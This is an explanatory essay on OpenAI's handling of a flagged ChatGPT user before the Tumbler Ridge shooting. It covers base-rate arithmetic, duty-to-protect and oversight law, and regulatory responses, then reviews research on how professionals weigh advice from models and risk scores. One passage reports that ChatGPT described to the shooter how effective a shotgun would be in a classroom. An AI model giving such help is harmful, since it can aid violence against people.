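The employees who wanted to tell the police have not publicly explained why. According to the Journal, they thought the violence might be real, which made the threat credible in their view. OpenAI's threshold required the threat to be imminent as well. The attack came about eight months later, so the company may well have been right in June that nothing was imminent. But a rule that requires both excludes people who are dangerous but not about to act, even though the police would have more time to help then.

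That is a good argument for a different threshold, but a weaker argument that OpenAI's decision was unreasonable at the time. Reviewers may have been equally alarmed by other accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. Outsiders can't tell how reliable the reviewers' alarm was without knowing how many such accounts there were, and OpenAI's leaders would have needed the same information to know how much weight to give it.

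### One real threat in a thousand flags

A company can't simply forward every flag to the police, because when real threats are rare, most flags can be false even if the software is accurate. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. The detection software catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 99 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who aren't.

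1. Of the 100 real threats, the software flags 99.
2. Of the remaining 99,999,900 users, it flags 0.1%, or about 100,000 people.
3. So about 100,100 people are flagged, and 99 of them are dangerous, which is about 1 in 1,000.

In terms of probability:

P(threat | flag) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The software is useful because a flagged user is about a thousand times more likely to be dangerous than a user picked at random. But real threats are so rare that even a tiny error rate among harmless users produces far more false flags than true ones. Catching all 100 threats would barely raise the share of flags that are real. Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it much more, but still only to about 1 in 100.

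This is a strong reason to have people read the flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. Reading 100,000 of them at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. A company with 100 million users can presumably afford that.

If the reviewers recognise 90% of the real threats and are wrongly alarmed by 1% of the harmless conversations, they would pick out about 89 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 1 in 12 of the people they pick out would be a real threat. A manager who dismisses a reviewer's recommendation by citing the 1-in-1,000 figure, which applied before the review, is ignoring what the review has added. OpenAI's employees had reached this review stage in June 2025, although nobody has published how accurate their judgements were.

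Even a reliable figure of 1 in 12 wouldn't settle whether to call the police. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, q the probability that a referral would prevent the attack, B the value of preventing it, and C the harm done by referring a harmless person. Leaving aside other costs, a referral does more good than harm on average if:

p × q × B > (1 − p) × C

If p is 1 in 12 and q is 1 in 4, preventing an attack has to matter more than 44 times as much as avoiding one needless referral. Most people would probably accept that ratio if the referral led to a quiet visit by an officer and a nurse, but fewer would if it led to an armed raid. The value of q is hard to guess. The police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over mental health, so they might have treated a tip as the evidence they lacked or as more of what they already knew. The detection software doesn't supply any of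 these quantities, so someone at the company has to judge them. Whether the law requires that person to take any care over the interests of strangers is a separate question.

### The duty to protect

Under the common law, which applies in both California and British Columbia, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The main exceptions arise when they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.

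The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar had told clinicians at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 American states that now impose such a duty, 17 that permit but do not require therapists to disclose a threat, and four that do neither.

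The victims in Tumbler Ridge were harder to identify in advance. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The province and the school district put the account history at over 29,000 messages, so the two sides may be counting different things. But CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) cites Mother Jones' reporting that ChatGPT had described to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Since *Tarasoff*, some courts have required a close connection between the danger and a particular victim, while others have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable.

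A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person with the information available at the time would have anticipated that kind of harm. OpenAI disputes foreseeability in lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known what he planned. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's software had flagged the user and its staff had discussed whether to call the police. However, foreseeing a crime doesn't by itself create a duty to prevent it. A neighbour who overhears a threat may foresee the violence as well as a therapist would, but in most places has no legal duty to report it.

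Lior argues for a narrow duty covering conversations that software has flagged as dangerous. She points out that chatbot companies don't owe their users the strict confidentiality that therapists do, so a duty to warn would conflict less with their other obligations. But even trained therapists find violence hard to predict, and a broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users more closely, or to stop monitoring so that they never learn anything that would oblige them to act. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. Her narrow duty doesn't entirely remove the incentive to stop monitoring, though, because a company that employs human reviewers would still be more exposed to liability than one that keeps no record of anybody's concerns.

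OpenAI rejects the comparison with therapists. In a filing on 18 November 2026, it argued that OpenAI, Altman and ChatGPT are not licensed psychotherapists under California law. It also argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as speech, and that ChatGPT is an online service rather than a product, which would defeat claims that it was defective. The licensing argument is clear and easy to apply. But the court in *Tarasoff* reasoned from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and the plaintiffs can argue that a company that reads and investigates a user's conversations also has a relevant relationship with that user.

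The filing answers 41 lawsuits brought by survivors, victims' families, the province and the school district. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who has the cases in federal court in California, may never reach the question of duty. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes OpenAI's earlier argument that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental health services and gun laws. The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026). Corley is due to hear arguments about moving the cases on 17 December. If they move, *Tarasoff* won't bind the Canadian courts, though they could still find its reasoning persuasive.

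Plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases have argued that the duty to protect applies to an AI company, but as of late November no judge had decided whether it does. Courts have gone further with claims about the chatbots themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims over a boy's suicide to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That case concerned harm to a user from the product, so the judge didn't have to decide whether a company must warn others about a user.

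### What directors owe when warnings reach them

Company law has its own rule about ignored warnings, which it calls red flags. The rule comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, and from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose employees had broken the law. As Delaware's courts later refined it, directors breach their duty of loyalty in either of two ways:

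- they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board
- they have such a system but consciously ignore what it tells them

Plaintiffs rarely win, because they have to show bad faith, not just a poor decision. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a well-known case that got past the early stage. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no process requiring managers to pass such reports on to it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim to proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors, who had allegedly failed to treat the first crash of a 737 MAX as a warning about the aircraft's safety.

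This duty governs how directors handle warnings, and doesn't require them to follow the advice in every warning. Directors fail to meet it if they arrange never to receive reports about dangerous users, but they have probably done enough if they receive such a report, question the investigators and keep the existing threshold for stated reasons, even if the decision turns out badly.

One flagged account among many would not normally reach a board, and nothing in the public record suggests that this one did. Repeated reports from investigators that the threshold was excluding people they considered dangerous would be different. Since February 2026, any AI company's directors would also find it hard to claim they had never heard of the risk. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that senior executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility,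 so that duty could cover an executive who hears the investigators' concerns and tells nobody.

The rule offers little to bereaved families, however, because directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Damages from a successful claim would normally go to OpenAI itself. According to press reports, the claims against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge are for negligence, defective products and aiding the attack. No reported decision appears to have applied *Caremark* or *Marchand* to an AI developer's handling of a warning about a user.

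### Pressure for a fixed rule

Canadian politicians want to stop letting companies decide when to alert the authorities. In February, Eby called for a national standard on when an AI company must do so. Federal ministers threatened to make changes themselves if OpenAI didn't. However, Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action* notes that the government's 2024 bill on online hate had stalled over complaints that it was too broad. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that enforceable duties are needed to cover the gap between OpenAI's promises and their implementation.

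Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing to make OpenAI pay the costs of the attack, including a new school, cut off some violent conversations automatically, and accept independent audits of its safety practices. In September the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI to account, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Her party then lost an election, and in mid-November she was urging the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue both the lawsuit and the campaign for the amendment.

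British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but mainly how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to produce documents, and that the company has asked a court to review the order. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada worries about duties to report. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, she says OpenAI was not necessarily obliged to volunteer information, and asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

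A reporting law that punished companies for failing to report threats, but never for needless reports, would give them good reason to forward flags after little or no review. In the invented example, the police would then receive 100,000 names and have to find the 99 dangerous people themselves.

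## How much weight should a recommendation get?

After OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged conversations, the company had two assessments of the same user, one from its software and one from its staff. Any organisation with a decision-support tool regularly has two such assessments, and when they disagree it must decide how much weight to give each. The exact weights can be worked out in a simple case, where a person and a model estimate the same number.

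### Combining two estimates

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay. A doctor and a model each make an estimate. Both are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero over many patients. Let h be the standard deviation of the doctor's errors (roughly, the size of a typical error), m the standard deviation of the model's errors, and r the correlation between them. If r is 0, knowing the doctor's error on a patient doesn't help predict the model's error. If r is 1, the errors rise and fall together.

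The hospital gives the model a weight of w and the doctor the rest:

Combined estimate = w × (model's estimate) + (1 − w) × (doctor's estimate)

The best w is the one that minimises the variance of the combined error, variance being the square of the standard deviation.

1. The variance is V = w²m² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rhm. The last term is needed because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.
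2. Its slope with respect to w is 2wm² − 2(1 − w)h² + 2(1 − 2w)rhm.
3. V is smallest where the slope is zero, which gives w(h² + m² − 2rhm) = h² − rhm.
4. So w = (h² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm).

Suppose the doctor's typical error is two days and the model's is one day, so h = 2 and m = 1. If their errors are unrelated, w = 4/5, so the model gets 80% of the weight. If the model then estimates 5 days and the doctor estimates 10, the hospital should plan for 6. If their errors are correlated with r = 0.5, w = (4 − 1) / (4 + 1 − 2) = 1, so the model gets all the weight and the hospital should plan for 5 days whatever the doctor estimates.

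| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight for the model | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error with a 50–50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.89 days | 1.12 days |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 0.97 days | 1.22 days |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.00 days | 1.32 days |

Here, averaging the doctor's estimate with the model's is always worse than using the model alone, whose typical error is one day. But a doctor who is much less accurate than the model can still improve the estimate if her errors are unrelated to the model's.

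The doctor's weight reaches zero when r equals m/h, and there is a simple way to end up there. Imagine a doctor who knows only what the model knows, and adds random mistakes of her own. Her error is then the model's error plus an independent one, which makes r exactly m/h. (Above that point the formula gives her a negative weight, because when she is higher than the model, both are probably too high. Few hospitals could measure r well enough to act on that, so it is sensible to stop at zero.)

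Now suppose she talks to the patient's daughter and learns that nobody at home can help him up the stairs. The model has no record of this, so her estimate adds new information. A person therefore adds value mainly through information the model lacks, although someone who reads the same chart better than a crude model does can add value too. Experience and seniority matter only so far as they bring one of those advantages.

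To use the formula, the hospital needs both sets of estimates for the same patients, which it can get from shadow running. But w is an average over many patients, and a single fact about one patient can justify a very different weight. Adam Hart, the nurse who found a dialysis catheter on a patient flagged for sepsis, was right to give the protocol's standard treatment almost no weight.

The formula also assumes that the model predicts what the hospital wants to know. Hospital records show when patients left, which may be days after they were well enough to leave, because some had to wait for a place in a care home. A model trained on those records may predict departures very accurately and still be a poor guide to when patients will recover. If its predictions of recovery time are three days too high on average and r is 0, its mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 3² = 10, and its best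 weight falls from 80% to 4/14, or 29%. The hospital could subtract three days if everyone waited equally long, but people who live alone may wait much longer than others. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because it would still show when patients left rather than when they recovered.

### From a forecast to an action

Many decisions are yes or no, and for these an accurate forecast isn't enough. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard rule in their study of radiologists. Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. The radiologist should recommend treatment or follow-up if:

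p / (1 − p) > (cost of a false positive) / (cost of a false negative)

The test for referring a chatbot user to the police had the same form. At St. Michael's Hospital, about 27% of the admissions that CHARTwatch flagged went on to have a bad outcome. If missing a deteriorating patient is ten times as bad as an unnecessary bedside check, staff should check anyone whose risk is above 1 in 11, or 9%, and 27% is well above that. But if the proposed action is a treatment whose side effects are half as bad as missing a deteriorating patient, the risk has to exceed 1 in 3, and 27% is too low.

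A doctor can therefore fully believe the score and still decline the treatment, because she weighs the harms of treating and not treating differently. She may be the right person to make that judgement, or the hospital may prefer to set one threshold for everybody. A tool that displays only "treat" or "don't treat" makes the disagreement hard to see, because its designer has already weighed those harms. If the tool shows a probability, the doctor and the hospital can debate the forecast and the threshold separately.

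### Professionals advised by language models

In recent experiments, professionals have often done better with a language model's advice than without it. But even with it, they have not reliably done better than the model alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw a response from a language model that searches and cites medical literature, judged whether the citations supported the response, and could then change the answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to replace 23 correct answers with wrong ones.

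The study's counts also let us calculate how other ways of using the advice would have performed. Physicians were initially right in 521 decisions. The model was wrong in 48 of those, but right in another 171 where the physician was initially wrong. So the model was right 521 − 48 + 171 = 644 times.

| Way of deciding | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 521 | 70.8% |
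| Physician who has seen the advice | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always following the model | 644 | 87.5% |
| Always following whichever was right | 692 | 94.0% |

Nobody can achieve the result in the last row in practice, but it shows that the physicians had something to contribute. They had difficulty knowing when their own answer was better than the model's. They switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

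The physicians relied heavily on the citations to decide whom to trust. That was reasonable, since the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority of raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But plausible citations for wrong answers were also very persuasive. Physicians who had been right when the model was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no citation supporting the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The gap is large, but it comes from only 48 cases.

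The multiple-choice format put the physicians at a disadvantage because they had no patient to examine or relative to ask, and so had little information that the model lacked. The questions also came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data. The same system built on Llama 4 scored 62.2% on open-ended questions drawn from case reports published after its training, but the change of format makes this score hard to compare with the multiple-choice results. The study had no missing outcomes because every question had a known answer, but choosing the expected answer in a test isn't the same as making a patient better.

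Earlier trials found smaller benefits. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which physicians who saw a model's standard output were 5 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses instead were 2.5 points more accurate than the control group, and both confidence intervals included zero.

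Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with these models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results. Documentation was better with a model's help, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26–36%, and the three studies that measured time found no overall saving. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

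Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines a tool that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used in 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and judged the tool's guidance consistent with local guidelines in 99% of them. However, the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first version. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, which could mean they ignored useful advice or had nothing to fix. The panel reviewed what clinicians wrote, without a comparison group, so the study can't show whether patients did better.

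These results fit an older and broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. In many experiments the AI was the better of the two, so this result doesn't mean that AI made people worse. MIT Sloan (2024) adds that the combinations fell short mainly on decision tasks and showed more promise on creative ones. They also tended to do well where people alone outperformed the AI. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the advice is wrong.

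Most of those experiments predate today's language models, so their average is a poor guide to any particular tool now. But the comparison is the right one for an organisation to make. If it tests its staff only with and without the tool, it won't learn whether the tool alone would have done better or worse.

### When seeing good advice doesn't help

To find out why people combine advice badly, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. It was an academic model from 2019, so current systems may well do better.

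The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had some useful information to add, but not much.

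Seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to it, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The AI's average effect combined gains and losses. Confident predictions that nothing was wrong improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but reduced accuracy among those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

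Radiologists made two mistakes that together explain this pattern. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated it as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist who sees a faint shadow may take a raised probability from the AI as separate confirmation, when the AI has only reacted to the same shadow.

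The weighting formula shows how this can do harm. If a doctor is better than the model, with h = 1 and m = 2, and r is 0.5, the best weight for the model is zero. If she ignores the correlation, she will give the model a weight of 20%, and her typical error will be 1.06 instead of the 1 she would have had without it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens in general. It defines the value of advice as the improvement the advice makes possible beyond what the person already knows, and weighs this against the harm from using the advice badly. The balance depends on how much of the model's information the person already has.

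- If they share little, even people who ignore the overlap benefit from advice, until the model becomes so good that it should decide alone.
- With a moderate overlap, a weak model makes people worse, and an organisation should withhold its advice until the model improves enough for the benefit to outweigh the double counting.
- With a large overlap, advising people is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone while the model is weak, and the model should decide alone once it is strong.

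This is a theory, and it assumes that people never learn to use the advice better. But Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their data that most cases should go either to a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's prediction or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can be taught to combine the evidence properly. An organisation that must by law keep a human in the decision can't send cases to the AI alone, but it could let staff form a view before they see the score.

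According to HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. But mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly if they had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. A hospital may therefore have to choose between the workflow that helps patients more and the one that is easier to defend in court, and it should test both on its own cases.

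Missing outcomes are a serious problem in radiology, because doctors order follow-up tests mostly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by asking five experienced chest radiologists to assess all 324 patients in the study and using their average opinion as the standard. The results held up when they defined the standard in several other ways. But the experiment measures agreement with experts, so any mistake the experts share with the participants won't count as an error. The researchers asked each radiologist for a probability as well as a recommendation, to separate the forecast from the consequences of a wrong decision.

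### Managers and judges who overrule a score

People were debating whether to overrule formulas long before machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians' predictions and simple statistical ones, and found that the statistical predictions were nearly always at least as accurate. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and that clinicians were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Meehl accepted that people should sometimes intervene, for example when a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg. The danger is that people will see such exceptions too often.

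Those studies mostly compare a person's judgement with a formula's, but in most organisations the person sees the formula's output and may overrule it. The useful evidence therefore comes from what happens after overrides.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still choose lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who did this more often hired workers who left sooner.

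Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Comparing managers who faced similar pools of applicants avoids this problem because it requires only the results of the people each manager hired, although the pools may have differed in ways the firms did not record. Using length of service as the target is more debatable. It matters to these firms because turnover is expensive and training takes up much of a worker's time there. But a manager who knowingly picked a faster or friendlier worker, accepting that the worker might leave earlier, would look mistaken by this measure.

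*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) covers these objections in more detail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang followed 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city through 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

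A judge may release more people than the tool recommends because she cares more about liberty, which wouldn't make her a bad forecaster. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If she released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened had she released the 85% with the lowest scores. Any difference in misconduct then comes from whom she released, not how many.

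On this comparison, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. Their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Roughly 69% of judges would have done better by picking the same number of people at random, though that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The other 10% of judges did better than the tool.

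It would be easy to get such a result by mistake, because a detained defendant has almost no chance to miss court or offend. Best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone in detention would put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less by chance. Some judges released almost everybody within a given range of scores, so their results show roughly how that whole group would have behaved if released. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%, which gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants.

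Among the defendants the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9%, so the judges' selection was slightly worse than no selection at all. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, roughly 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free. The method assumes the line also holds for judges more lenient than most of those in the data. Several other ways of drawing the line gave similar results.

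The objection about the wrong target is harder to answer. The judges may have cared about violence but not missed court dates. The researchers repeated the analysis with violent offences alone, and again with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. In the cost-weighted version, 91% of the judges did worse than the tool. However, the data record arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest some groups more readily for the same behaviour, that bias will affect both the tool's scores and the measure of its success, and reweighting the offences won't remove it.

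The judges may also have pursued goals that the score leaves out. The law in that city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they were not supposed to pursue other aims. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the tool in release rates for defendants with the same underlying risk, but fairness and accuracy tended to go together. The researchers accept that it would be much harder to tell a poor forecast from a different goal at sentencing, where a judge like the one in *Loomis* is allowed to consider several aims.

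Other evidence suggests that judges use recommendations for reasons besides forecasting. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may expect less blame if it goes wrong. Following recommendations more often, in either setting, wouldn't show that judges had become better at weighing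 the evidence.

The bail result may not carry over to jobs where staff learn more about each case. These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A social worker who visits a family has a much better chance of learning something that a score omits. Even desk staff may notice that a score is based on bad data, as call workers in Allegheny County's child protection service apparently did.

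An organisation that wants to keep good overrides and prevent bad ones can learn most from the 10% of judges in the study who beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience didn't predict which judges beat the tool, though former police officers were less likely to. In a survey, the judges who beat it put more emphasis on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after a defendant in another case had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

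Counting overrides would not have separated the two groups, and the researchers could not reliably grade individual judges even with about 600 cases each. Rules for reviewing overrides therefore have to be based on the reasons people give. Someone might override the tool because "he is on dialysis" or because "I had a bad case last week", but only the dialysis is information about the patient that the score may have missed.

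## What goes wrong when advice is accepted only if it confirms a prior view?

People who accept only the advice they agree with make the same decisions they would have made without it, but many of those decisions now appear to have independent support. This selective adherence also leaves much less to check than an override does. When a judge overrides a risk score, the disagreement goes on record, and somebody can check later whether the judge or the score was right.

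### Support for decisions that never changed

Suppose a caseworker decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a grant. On her own, she would be right in 70% of them. A tool is right in 80%, both when she is right and when she is wrong.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Caseworker wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
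| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

With only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 560 + 60 = 620 cases. They disagree in the other 380, and the tool is right in 240 of those.

If the caseworker accepts the tool's advice only when it agrees with her, she keeps her own answer in all 1,000 cases. Her accuracy stays at 70%, although following the tool throughout would have raised it to 80%. She can truthfully report that the tool supported 620 of her decisions, an adherence rate of 62%, even though it changed none of her answers.

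The tool's agreement does indicate that her answer is more likely to be right. When the two agree, they are right in 560 of 620 cases (90%), but when she keeps her answer despite the tool's disagreement, she is right in only 140 of 380 (37%). A colleague who sees both figures can tell which decisions are less reliable. If the colleague sees only the 620 supported decisions, 90% of them will turn out to be correct, and the colleague may wrongly conclude that the tool improved her decisions.

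In practice, agreement is also usually less informative than it is when errors are independent. Suppose instead that the caseworker is wrong in every case where the tool is wrong, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty records. They would then agree in 900 cases but be right in only 78% of them, and the tool would be right in all 100 disagreements. Her file would contain more supporting advice than before, but each piece would be weaker evidence that she was right.

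### Accepting only one kind of advice

The caseworker treated "yes" and "no" advice alike, so the tool did not change her decisions. If someone accepts only one kind of advice, their decisions will shift in that direction.

Suppose an immigration officer would detain 500 of 1,000 people, and a tool independently recommends detaining 500 of the same 1,000. They agree on detaining 250 people, only the officer would detain another 250, and only the tool recommends detaining 250 more. If the officer always accepts advice to detain and always ignores advice to release, he detains the 500 people he would have detained anyway, plus the 250 whom only the tool recommended detaining. That makes 750, although following either his own view or the tool's advice alone would have led to 500 detentions.

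If the officer would detain a share a of people and the tool a share b, the share detained under this rule is:

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A third independent source of advice, used the same way, would raise detentions from 750 to 875. If the officer accepted only advice to release, a single tool would lower them to 250. The tool is the same in both cases and is not biased towards either outcome.

Adherence also rises. If the tool had no influence, the officer's decisions would match its advice in 500 cases. Under one-sided acceptance they match in 750, because he follows every recommendation to detain. Managers who watch only adherence might conclude that he had learned to trust the tool.

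Acting on either of two warnings can be sensible when the response is as minor as a bedside check. But detention harms the person detained, so whoever adopts such a rule should know that it means detaining 750 people, and decide whether they want that.

### Experiments with teachers and escape routes

To test whether people use advice this way, researchers have to vary the advice while keeping the rest of the case the same. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). They call one form of this behaviour "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

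Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some learned that an algorithm had produced the score, others that consultants had, and all learned that the scores were 95% accurate. The researchers made the two kinds of evidence conflict by never giving the teacher with the lowest score the worst written evaluation.

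The first experiment tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed the score more often when it came from an algorithm. The second and third also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. In one version all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames, and in the other the lowest-scoring teacher was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The percentages are the share of participants who let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

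| Experiment | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants | Moroccan-Dutch surname | Dutch surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

(The surname comparisons include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.)

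Participants in the first two experiments treated the algorithm much like the consultants, and mostly ignored both. About 80% instead let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation. In the second experiment, they were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch surname. This difference is the evidence for selective adherence, and it is rather thin. The gap is about 47 people against 35, and it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had justified by predicting the direction in advance.

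The evidence is even weaker for software. The figures were nearly the same, 11.6% and 10.6%, among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the score, but 12.9% and 6.2% among those who thought consultants had. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the algorithm to make the bias worse, reasoning that people would feel freer to act on their prejudices when given a seemingly neutral number. They found no sign of that, though the sample was too small to compare the two groups precisely.

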